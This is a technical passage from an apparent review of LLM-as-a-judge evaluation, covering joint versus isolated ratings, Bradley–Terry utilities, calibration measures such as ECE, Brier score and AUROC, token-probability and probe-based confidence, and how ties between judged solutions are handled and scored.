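Guan and Du give an example in which the two solutions are almost identical. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counting as different. Both solutions find that 7 must sit between 1 and 2, which allows two orders, and that the remaining numbers have four valid orders. Solution A fixes the position of 7 and answers 8. Solution B also multiplies by the seven positions that 7 can take and answers 56, which is correct. The solutions differ only in this factor of seven, so a judge comparing them only needs to decide whether rotations count. Four of five single-aspect judges preferred B, and the fifth, which checked units, had no preference. Guan and Du suggest that a judge seeing A alone might miss the error, but they don't show judgments of either solution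 alone.

Two programs for the same problem can use methods that differ in speed, and reading them together makes the difference easier to see. In the LiveCodeBench problem about groups and divisors, isolated ratings led to the choice of a program that was too slow. With joint ratings, Singh and colleagues' system chose a correct program that lists the divisors of each group's size and looks them up, which takes far fewer steps.

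### Do isolated ratings lack a common scale?

Singh and colleagues base their argument that isolated ratings lack a common scale on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. The model gives each option i a number s_i, called its utility, and sets the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the utilities. Utilities of 2 and 1 give the first option a 73% chance of winning, and so do utilities of 102 and 101. Comparison results alone therefore cannot determine the level of the utilities. Zhou and colleagues, who use the model to rank programs, handle this by adding a small penalty that keeps the utilities near zero.

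In the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine the differences between utilities, but not a constant added to all of them. Singh and colleagues write that the utilities are fixed only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves their order. That is too broad for this model, because doubling utilities of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 preserves their order but raises the first option's chance of winning from 73% to 88%.

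The model can also describe judgments of correctness. Suppose solution i has probability p_i of being correct, solution j has probability p_j, and the two are independent. If exactly one of them is correct, the probability that it is i is

p_i(1 − p_j) / [p_i(1 − p_j) + p_j(1 − p_i)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with s_i equal to the log odds, log(p_i / (1 − p_i)). If one pair has probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 and another has 0.4 and 0.1, then in both pairs, given that exactly one solution is correct, it is the first with probability 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%. The pairs are therefore indistinguishable from comparisons alone, even though the winner of the first pair is probably right and the winner of the second is probably wrong.

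For correctness, an answer key supplies the constant that comparisons lack, because a researcher can count how many of the solutions rated 8 are correct. Buvanesh and colleagues use a prompt for unfinished solutions that defines the score as the chance of reaching a correct answer, so a 5 means about 50%. A judge asked about correctness may therefore still have a scale to use, even though comparisons don't provide one.

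A judge may still use the scale inconsistently. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the ratings within a problem, so it suffers only when the judge's standard shifts between solutions to the same problem or the judge misjudges a particular solution. The HMMT example is a misjudgment. The judge gave the incorrect solution a 10 almost every time, so its standard was steady, but it had missed the error. Another solution included the case the judge had overlooked.

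*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these explanations with an experiment on language quality. Eight models graded responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone, using detailed definitions of each grade. The paper measures their agreement with human grades by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights each grade equally. Adding three graded examples to the prompt, which should clarify the scale, raised the score by about 4 points on average. Showing the judge two responses to the same question, with no human grades for either, raised it by about 9. An unclear scale may have been part of the problem, but seeing a competing response helped more than seeing graded examples.

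Joint viewing also makes a solution's rating depend on the others in the prompt. The incorrect HMMT solution received low ratings in most random groups, but it might well get a 10 again in a group where every solution's answer is 576. A rule such as "accept any solution rated 8 or above" could therefore accept a solution in one group and reject the same solution in another.

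## Whether the stated confidence can be trusted

A program can use a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck. For that purpose, verdicts labelled "high" only need to be correct more often than verdicts labelled "low". A program can also treat the confidence as a probability, for example by accepting any verdict above 90%. Verdicts given with 90% confidence then need to be correct about nine times in ten. A judge can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

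### Two measures of calibration

Checking the calibration of confidence labels requires assigning each label a probability. In an invented example, a developer counts "low" as 60%, "medium" as 80% and "high" as 90%, then runs a judge on ten mixed pairs with known answers.

| Label | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |
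| Medium | 80% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 5 points |
| High | 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is a group of verdicts, n is the total number of verdicts, acc is the share of a group's verdicts that are correct, and conf is the group's average stated confidence. The ten verdicts give 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.10. The stated confidence is too high in every group, so this judge is overconfident by 10 percentage points on average.

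The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_j (c_j − z_j)²

A correct verdict at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, but an incorrect one adds 0.81. The low, medium and high confidence groups add 0.52, 0.76 and 0.84, so the Brier score is 2.12 / 10 = 0.212. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always states 50% scores 0.25.

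The ECE depends partly on the developer's choices. For numerical confidence, researchers often group verdicts into intervals of 10 percentage points, and Radharapu and colleagues note that other widths can give different results. For verbal labels, the ECE also depends on the number assigned to each label. If the developer had counted "low" as 50% and both other labels as 75%, the same ten verdicts would have an ECE of zero. Setting each label's number to the measured share of its verdicts that were correct is sensible, but it takes far more than ten verdicts, because three correct out of four is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%.

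### Calibration and ranking

A common measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help identify the wrong verdicts, and 1 means that every correct verdict has higher confidence than every incorrect one. Seven of the ten verdicts are correct and three are incorrect, which gives 21 pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict. The correct verdict has higher confidence in 9 pairs and ties in 7, so the AUROC is 12.5 / 21, or about 0.60.

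*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach zero ECE by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. The table compares the original labels with this strategy and with another that ranks perfectly.

| Confidence given to the ten verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high, as above | 0.10 | 0.212 | 0.60 |
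| 70% for every verdict | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the seven correct, 80% for the three incorrect | 0.31 | 0.199 | 1.00 |

A constant 70% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the three errors. Under the 90%-or-80% strategy, which is badly calibrated, rechecking every verdict below 90% would find all three. A developer could also use some checked verdicts to replace the two numbers with better-calibrated ones, which is called recalibration. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the confidence levels separate correct verdicts from errors, so this strategy gets a better Brier score despite its high ECE.

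### Stated confidence on mathematics and code

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are correct. Radharapu and colleagues give separate figures for mathematics and code. Their judges compared two responses, reasoned in writing, gave a verdict and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. They also measured confidence by agreement, calling the judge ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and taking the share of calls that gave the most common verdict. The table shows results for pairs from MATH and from MBPP-Plus, a set of Python programming problems.

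| Judge and task | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, mathematics | 95.6% | 0.036 | 0.290 |
| Qwen 32B, code | 67.3% | 0.233 | 0.037 |
| Llama 70B, mathematics | 69.4% | 0.137 | 0.104 |
| Llama 70B, code | 59.9% | 0.183 | 0.274 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics | 95.3% | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, code | 53.3% | 0.365 | 0.301 |
| Llama Scout, mathematics | 59.8% | 0.251 | 0.202 |
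| Llama Scout, code | 50.1% | 0.016 | 0.467 |

Qwen 32B seems well calibrated on mathematics and badly calibrated on code, but its stated confidence was probably similar on both. The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so its average confidence on mathematics was between 92% and 99%. If its calibration errors on code were all overconfidence, its average confidence there was about 90%. Its accuracy was 28 points lower on code than on mathematics, but its average confidence was only perhaps 2 to 9 points lower. So it seems well calibrated on mathematics in large part because it was right on almost every pair.

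GPT-OSS-20B shows the same pattern more strongly, although its verdict format explains part of it. This judge could declare a tie, but the researchers counted a verdict as correct only if it ranked the better response higher, so every tie counted as an error, even when a tie was reasonable.

Llama Scout had the lowest ECE for code but was right no more often than a coin toss, so its stated confidence must have averaged close to 50%. That figure may reflect real uncertainty, or the model may have copied the number 50 from the example output in its prompt, but in either case it would not help a program find the correct solution.

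Agreement between calls can also mislead, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. An ECE of 0.467 at about 50% accuracy implies that Llama Scout's ten calls almost always agreed on code. On mathematics, Qwen 32B's calls disagreed more than its high accuracy warranted. For Qwen, agreement was much better calibrated than stated confidence on code but much worse on mathematics, so a developer would have to test both measures on the intended task.

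These results also mean that a correction fitted on one task can't be relied on for another. A correction fitted to Qwen's mathematics verdicts would leave a confidence of about 90% almost unchanged, but on code that confidence should be lowered to about 67%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this problem and reports ranking and calibration separately.

Changing the prompt may improve calibration a little. Radharapu and colleagues compared prompts with and without an instruction to express doubts in the reasoning. They used the Kuiper statistic, which is the range of the running total of differences between outcome and confidence, added in order of increasing confidence. Lower is better. On the 0–100 scale, scores improved with the instruction for three of four Llama judges, from 0.178 to 0.145 for Llama 70B. However, the two prompts also described confidence differently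 and gave different example numbers, 50 and 30, so the instruction may not account for all of the improvement.

Small models may hardly vary their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked for a percentage, gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. These models were stating confidence in their own answers, not judging other solutions. If a judge behaves the same way, asking for "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a percentage is unlikely to help, because the judge would label almost every verdict "high".

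### Token probabilities

A program can also take the judge's confidence from the probability of the token that states the verdict. On 490 pairs of chat responses, Landesberg compared this method with asking the judge for the probability that response A is better. The table groups the pairs by that probability and shows how often A actually won.

| Probability range | Asked directly: average | A won | Token probability: average | A won |
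|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error across the five ranges was 0.12 for the directly stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. Unlike the ECE, this average weights every range equally. Weighting each range by the number of probabilities in it would probably have made the token probabilities look even worse, because most of them were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37. The directly stated probabilities weren't always reliable either, since A won less often when the judge gave it about a 69% chance than when the judge gave it about a 43% chance.

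Landesberg recommends asking for a probability instead of using token probabilities or a 1–5 confidence scale, but gives no calibration figure for the 1–5 scale, so the case against that scale is weaker. A preference between chat answers is also harder to predict than correctness.

Token probabilities can be badly calibrated and still rank answers well. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three small open models solve problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each model then judged its own solutions one at a time, answering YES or NO to whether each was correct. A solution's score was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

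Between 68% and 96% of these scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so rounding them to whole percentages would have erased most of the differences. The exact values still had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.87 with the exact probability but 0.58 with only the YES or NO. The difference between 0.98 and 0.999 helped show which answers were wrong, even if neither number was a realistic probability.

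Token probabilities may be less informative when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Radharapu and colleagues tested a confidence score based on these probabilities for seven judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is correct and one is incorrect. The score's AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.64, and close to 0.5 for most judges. These judges wrote out their reasoning, while Gulati and Wunder took the probability at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning often settles the verdict before the judge reaches the final token, as it does for isolated ratings. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't establish that reasoning caused the difference in results.

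Studies disagree about which measure of a model's confidence in its own answers is most reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated, another in which token probabilities were better for less common questions, and a third in which agreement among repeated answers was better. It also finds that the result can depend on how researchers compare the measures, even when the answers are the same.

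### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

While a model processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that uses these activations to predict whether the judge's verdict is correct. Building a probe requires access to the judge's activations and a set of verdicts already marked as correct or incorrect.

Radharapu and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, to a middle layer of the network at the last token. They trained it on 4,000 verdicts, half about correctness and half about preference, and chose the weights that minimised the Brier score. The probe's ECE stayed between 0.03 and 0.08 on both mathematics and code for all four judges in the table above. The next table shows its results on whole benchmarks.

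| Judge and benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, five correctness benchmarks | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| Qwen 32B, five correctness benchmarks | 0.108 | 0.028 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probe was trained on verdicts from the same collection as the five correctness benchmarks, but not on any from JudgeBench or RewardBench. It still helped on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, which is easier and consists largely of chat, the probe's confidence was too low, while Qwen's usual high confidence was close to its actual accuracy of 94%.

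The probe improved ranking much less than calibration. On JudgeBench it halved Llama 70B's ECE, but the AUROC was 0.58 for both the probe and stated confidence. For Qwen, the AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. The probe seems mainly to have learned how much to lower the judge's confidence overall, and little about which verdicts were wrong. It could also learn the judge's error rate from 4,000 marked verdicts, which the judge didn't have when stating its confidence.

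Gulati and Wunder found larger improvements in ranking. Their probe is a small neural network that uses activations from 32 attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different positions in the text. They trained it on several thousand marked answers for each model and dataset. To compare it with the YES probability, they measured the share of all errors that fell in the lowest-scoring 5% of answers, as if a person could review only that many. The last column, calculated from the error rates, shows the largest share of errors that any method could catch.

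| Model and dataset | AUROC, YES probability | AUROC, probe | Errors caught, YES probability | Errors caught, probe | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.88 | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.86 | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.81 | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.82 | 0.91 | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.85 | 0.89 | 16% | 17% | 19% |
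| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.70 | 0.86 | 8% | 10% | 10% |

For Llama on MATH, nearly every answer the probe selected for review was wrong. But it caught only 10% of the errors, because about half of the answers were wrong and the person could review only 5% of all answers. For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe caught a larger share of the errors despite its slightly lower AUROC. Gulati and Wunder prove that, at a given error rate, AUROC depends on the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible amount of review. It therefore gives reviewing 80% of answers as much weight as reviewing 5%.

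These scores are not probabilities. Gulati and Wunder reported no calibration figures because their training method changed the proportion of errors in the probe's training data, which shifts its outputs. It is also unclear whether the probe detects that an answer is correct or that the model believes it is correct, since the two usually coincide in a training set of correct and incorrect answers.

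The probes also depended heavily on their training conditions. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the second dataset's training problems. In five of the six tests, the YES probability, which needs no training, ranked answers better than the transferred probe. The model's numerical precision and the permitted length of its solutions also differed between the datasets, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop.

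### Deciding when to consult a better judge

A system can limit its costs by using a cheap judge for most problems and a better one for the rest, but it needs to know where the better judge would help most. Landesberg tested three signals for this on 500 chat prompts with four candidate responses each. He defined the gain as the difference in quality between the response with the highest reference score and the one the cheap judge chose.

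| Signal from the cheap judge | Correlation with the gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between its two highest scores | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| Spread of five repeated scores | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| Width of the interval it states around each score | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.36 |

When the system could consult the better judge on a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with the widest intervals achieved 26% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while choosing by margin achieved 5%. The margin could hardly have worked, because the highest score was tied on 99% of the prompts. This result is therefore weak evidence about margins on scales that produce fewer ties.

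The cheap judge's 95% intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, so they were generally too narrow. Their relative widths were still useful, though this usefulness may be fragile. In a further test on 300 prompts, the correlation between width and gain was only 0.10.

These signals are also likely to be less useful when the task is to find a correct solution. The expected gain is the probability that the cheap judge chose wrongly, multiplied by the loss when it does. Interval width had a correlation of only 0.08 with a wrong choice, but 0.34 with the size of the loss. In chat, that size varies because the chosen response may be slightly or much worse than the best one. In a mixed pair, every wrong choice loses the same amount, leaving only the weaker correlation with whether the choice was wrong. Landesberg's result on 512 MATH problems, where each response was either correct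 or incorrect, fits this explanation, with a correlation of 0.13 between interval width and gain.

Recognising a probable error is also different from knowing whether more computation would fix it. Gulati and Wunder tested this on GSM8K by replacing a model's first answer with the majority answer from five new attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, doing this on all 1,308 problems corrected 120 wrong answers and replaced 28 correct answers with wrong ones. When they allowed extra attempts on only 10% of the problems, choosing those problems with the probe raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points over choosing at random, while choosing them with the YES probability raised it by about 1.0 point.

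A detector based on seven surface features, such as the solution's length and number of digits, gained 1.2 points, so some of the useful information is in the solution's appearance. For Gemma 3 12B, whose YES probability already ranked answers well, the probe and the YES probability each gained 0.9 points.

### A training reward that favours certainty

Training can itself make a judge overconfident. Singh and colleagues trained one model, in a method they call V1-PairRL, both to write programs and to rate pairs of them. The reward for rating solutions A and B is

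r = ½ · Σ_i 1(|v_i − y_i| ≤ 0.2) · (1 − |v_i − y_i|)

The sum covers the two solutions, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each solution therefore earns the same reward as in the researchers' training on isolated ratings, with v_i as the rating and y_i as the truth. The judge collapsed to middle scores here too without the 0.2 limit. When the researchers trained a judge on isolated ratings without the limit, the model also became worse at writing programs.

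Suppose the judge is 60% sure that a solution is correct. The table shows what different ratings would earn on average for that solution, without the factor of ½, and the expected Brier score.

| Rating v | Reward without the limit | Reward with the limit | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

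The limit again favours a rating of 1, whereas the expected Brier score is best at 0.6, the true probability of being correct. In general, if the probability of correctness is p and the stated confidence is v, the expected Brier score is p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v², which is lowest at v = p. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a training method built on this property. It adapts the Brier score to the tokens in which a model states its confidence, so that a model with a two-in-three chance of being right gets the best expected score by stating 67%.

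Even without the limit, the reward does not favour middle scores. Its expected value is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)v, which increases with the rating v when p is above 0.5 and decreases when p is below 0.5. The best rating is therefore 1 or 0, except when p is exactly 0.5 and all ratings earn the same. The collapse to middle scores must have come from the training process. Perhaps the judge could barely tell correct programs from incorrect ones at first, so no rating earned much more than 0.5 on average and training did little to move its scores away from the middle.

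The reward makes the gap between two ratings a poor measure of confidence. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to only program A being correct and 40% to only program B being correct. It maximizes its expected reward by giving A a 10 and B a 1, the same ratings it would give if it were certain of A. The correct program still gets the higher rating more often than not, but the nine-point gap no longer distinguishes a near-guess from a firm conclusion, so a system that weights verdicts by the gap would give both the same weight.

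The choice of training pairs could add to the overconfidence. Singh and colleagues left out pairs of two incorrect programs, because the model could otherwise learn to write empty programs that were easy to rate as wrong. At least half of the programs the judge rated in training were therefore correct. On a hard problem with one correct solution out of 16, most pairs contain two incorrect solutions, and a judge trained this way may start by overestimating the chance that either is correct.

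## Ties, and pairs that are both right or both wrong

A judge of correctness should call a pair a tie if both solutions are correct or both are incorrect. It can also call a tie when only one is correct, either because its scale is too coarse to separate the two solutions or because it can't tell which one is correct. These ties all look the same in the results, and only an answer key shows whether the two solutions were equally correct.

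### How many pairs are mixed

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. Two attempts are both correct with probability p² and both incorrect with probability (1 − p)². Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), because either attempt can be the correct one.

| Success rate p | Both correct | Both incorrect | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 18% |
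| 30% | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |

At a 90% success rate, only 18% of pairs of independent attempts contain exactly one correct solution. That share never exceeds half at any success rate, so a perfect judge would call a tie at least half the time.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Over a whole benchmark, the share of mixed pairs is 2m(1 − m) minus twice the variance of p across problems, where m is the average success rate. For example, if a benchmark has two problems and a model always solves one and never solves the other, m is 50% but there are no mixed pairs.

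A researcher can count the pairs of each kind in a fixed pool of solutions. In the HMMT example from Buvanesh and colleagues, 45 of 128 solutions were correct, so 46% of the possible pairs are mixed, 42% are both incorrect and 12% are both correct. With one correct solution among 16, only 15 of the 120 pairs are mixed.

### What a forced choice returns for the rest

When a judge has to choose between two equally correct solutions, something other than correctness must decide the verdict, possibly presentation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) used pairs of answers with the same content, but with source labels and other citation-like features added to one of them. The judges could call a tie, which was the right verdict. On 200 pairs from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-5.5 chose the version with the added features 85.8% of the time, Claude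 Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the effect, which was strongest when the added material included source labels.

Chance can also decide the winner. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares ratings with pairwise preferences from two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their ratings of the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both models still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, but their verdicts often flipped when the ratings were nearly equal.

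When a system only has to choose between two solutions, an arbitrary winner does no harm on these pairs, because the result is correct or incorrect either way. The harm comes from treating the win as evidence that the solution is correct. If a judge picks the correct solution in a share a of mixed pairs, then

P(winner is correct) = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

With a = 85%, the winner is correct 96.3% of the time when p is 90% and 16.3% of the time when p is 10%. The judge adds 6.3 percentage points in both cases, but most winners on the harder problem are still wrong.

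A solution can win several comparisons and still be wrong. Guan and Du ran knockout tournaments among 16 solutions written by GPT-5.2 for each HMMT problem. On 57% of the problems, none of the 16 was correct, so a wrong solution won four rounds in a row. A confidence label may not reveal this, since a judge can be rightly confident that one wrong solution is better than another. A system needs a separate judgment of whether the winner is likely to be correct, such as a rating whose relationship to correctness has been tested.

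### Ties created by the scale

Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values. It gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of responses, while the reference scores tied on 16.1%. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score.

The small number of values can't fully explain the ties at the top, as Landesberg suggests it does. If the judge had used 20 values evenly and independently, two responses would have tied 5% of the time, and responses would have shared the top score in about 10% of prompts. So the scores must have bunched together within each prompt. Since a third of the pairs still received different scores, the judge seems mostly to have separated weaker responses from a group tied for first place.

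Landesberg's simulation also suggests that 20 levels are enough for most purposes. It measures recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves. Replacing continuous scores with 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while using five levels lowered it to 40.8%.

In a subsample of 500 prompts, averaging five sampled scores per response cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the new distinctions were probably noise.

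A pairwise prompt separated the tied responses better. Landesberg had the same judge directly compare the two responses in 3,662 pairs that had equal ratings but different reference scores. The prompt allowed a tie, but the judge picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. So for most of these pairs, the judge could detect a difference when it saw both responses, even though it had rated them equally.

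A high tie rate is less surprising when the judge assesses correctness. On 512 problems from MATH, with four solutions each, the ratings tied on 37% of pairs. If the solutions were independent attempts, at least about half of the pairs should have been both right or both wrong. The judge therefore rated the two solutions differently in many such pairs. Its recovery was only 31.8%.

### Ties encouraged by the prompt

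Instructions meant to remove a bias can also produce ties. Zhao and colleagues tested five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to strict instructions to ignore citations and declare a tie when the content was equivalent. They used three kinds of pairs in which the answers differed in substance:

| Pair | Human assessment | What a tie means |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is correct and the other is incorrect | A clear winner | The judge missed the correct answer |
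| Both final answers are correct, but one explanation omits a necessary step | Both annotators preferred the complete explanation in 91 of 100 pairs | The judge missed a difference in quality |
| Both final answers are correct, and one explanation is slightly more specific | Both annotators preferred the more specific one in only 1 of 100 pairs | The judge may be expressing reasonable uncertainty |

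The stricter prompts stopped the judges from choosing worse answers because of their citations, but also led them to declare ties in some cases where they had justifiably preferred the complete explanation. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, accuracy stayed at or above 93.0%.

How much a missing step matters depends on what the judge is for. A judge of quality should notice it, because it is a defect in a proof or an explanation. A judge that grades only the final answer should declare a tie if both answers are correct.

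### Five ways to score a tie

When a benchmark has a right answer for every pair, a researcher must decide how to count the judge's ties. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, give enough detail to compare the options. They tested several judging methods on 2,575 pairs of chat answers from MT-Bench, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. One method, TICK, which evaluates answers against a checklist, picked a winner for 64.13% of pairs and was right on 84.36% of those. It called a tie on 34.66%, and 1.21% of its outputs were invalid.

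The table applies five rules to these figures. Every rule except exclusion counts the invalid outputs as errors. The 70% accuracy of the second call is an assumption.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | Accuracy on decided pairs only | 84.4% |
| Give half credit | 54.10 + 34.66 / 2 | 71.4% |
| Pick a winner at random | Same as half credit, on average | 71.4% |
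| Count them as errors | 0.8436 × 64.13 | 54.1% |
| Make a second call that is right 70% of the time | 54.10 + 0.70 × 34.66 | 78.4% |

The rule for counting ties changes which method looks best. OpenRubric, another method in the comparison, never tied and was right on 79.86% of pairs. TICK beats it if ties are excluded but loses under the other four rules. To match OpenRubric, TICK would need a second call that was right on 74.3% of the tied pairs. Those pairs may well be harder than the ones it decided the first time.

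Excluding ties is reasonable if a person or a better judge will handle them and the researcher reports the tie rate, without which the result can be misleading. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that assess search results, the ties were pairs on which the verdict changed when the order was reversed. With ties excluded, every model was more than 85% accurate. On about 75% of the ties, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, so the confidence label would not have identified these pairs as undecided.

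A system that must return a solution has to choose even when ratings tie. If it chooses at random, counting each tie as half correct gives its expected accuracy on pairs. In Landesberg's main experiment, the better response had the higher rating in 67.6% of the pairs without ties, but accuracy was 55.2% when ties were included and counted as half correct. When several solutions share the top rating, the chance that a random choice is correct equals the share of them that are correct. For the LiveCodeBench problem with twelve top-rated solutions, that share is 25%, so half credit would be too high.

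The rule for scoring ties hardly matters when ties are rare. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts come from token probabilities, which give much finer scores. Only 0.15% of judgments were exact ties. The researchers counted these as errors, but giving them half credit would have raised accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Chen and colleagues choose the rule for turning scores into verdicts before the judge sees any answers. Their program picks a winner only if one score exceeds the other by more than a set margin. Otherwise it returns a tie, abstains or applies a fixed rule for choosing a winner, depending on the task. This prevents a researcher from seeing the results and then picking the rule that makes them look best.

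### Equal scores as ranking errors

Buvanesh and colleagues measure a judge by its ranking error, the share of mixed pairs that it fails to put in the right order:

Ranking error = (1 / (|C⁺| · |C⁻|)) · Σ 1(ŝ_incorrect ≥ ŝ_correct)

C⁺ and C⁻ are the sets of correct and incorrect solutions to a problem, and ŝ is a solution's score. The sum covers every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution. It leaves out pairs in which both solutions are correct or both are incorrect, because neither order would be wrong.

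The paper describes the measure in words as the share of pairs in which the incorrect solution scores higher, but the "≥" sign means that equal scores also count as errors. Counting ties as errors fits the researchers' stated aim of finding out whether correct solutions receive higher scores than incorrect ones, since a pair in which both solutions are rated 10 fails that test. The researchers also tell the judge in the prompt that equal ratings imply a tie.

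Counting ties as errors makes a judge look worse than it would be in use. A judge that gave every solution a 10 would have a ranking error of 100%, although choosing at random among its top-rated solutions would be no worse than having no judge. Part of an improvement in ranking error can also come from breaking ties, even at random. If ties received half credit, breaking them at random would bring no improvement on average.

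### "No preference" as an abstention

Guan and Du offer the "no preference" option to avoid the noise, and possibly the extra tokens, of a forced choice. In a single match between two correct or two incorrect solutions, the noise doesn't affect whether the chosen solution is correct, but it can when several judges vote on a pair with one correct and one incorrect solution.

In each match, five judges compare two solutions, each on a different aspect. A judge with no preference votes for neither, and the solution with more votes wins. In one match, on a problem from the AIME mathematics competition, one solution gave the correct answer, 113, and the other gave 7. Three judges preferred the correct solution, the judge of edge cases preferred the incorrect one, and the judge of units had no preference, so the correct solution won by three votes to one.

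Letting judges abstain keeps uninformed votes from outweighing informed ones. Suppose two judges prefer the correct solution, one prefers the incorrect one, and two have no relevant evidence. If those two abstain, the correct solution wins by two votes to one. If they must vote and choose at random, both will pick the incorrect solution a quarter of the time, and it will win by three votes to two.

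If the votes are equal, or if every judge abstains, the program picks a winner at random, so the result doesn't show whether the judges thought both solutions were right or both were wrong. Guan and Du vary the aspects and the number of judges in their ablations, but they don't report a test without the "no preference" option, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

### A statistical model of ties

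The Bradley–Terry model gives no probability to a tie. A common workaround is to record each tie as half a win for each side, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) says earlier work on Chatbot Arena did. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that a model with its own tie probability, such as Davidson's (1970), is more natural.

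Davidson's model gives each option a positive strength π, which is e^s in terms of the Bradley–Terry utility s. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

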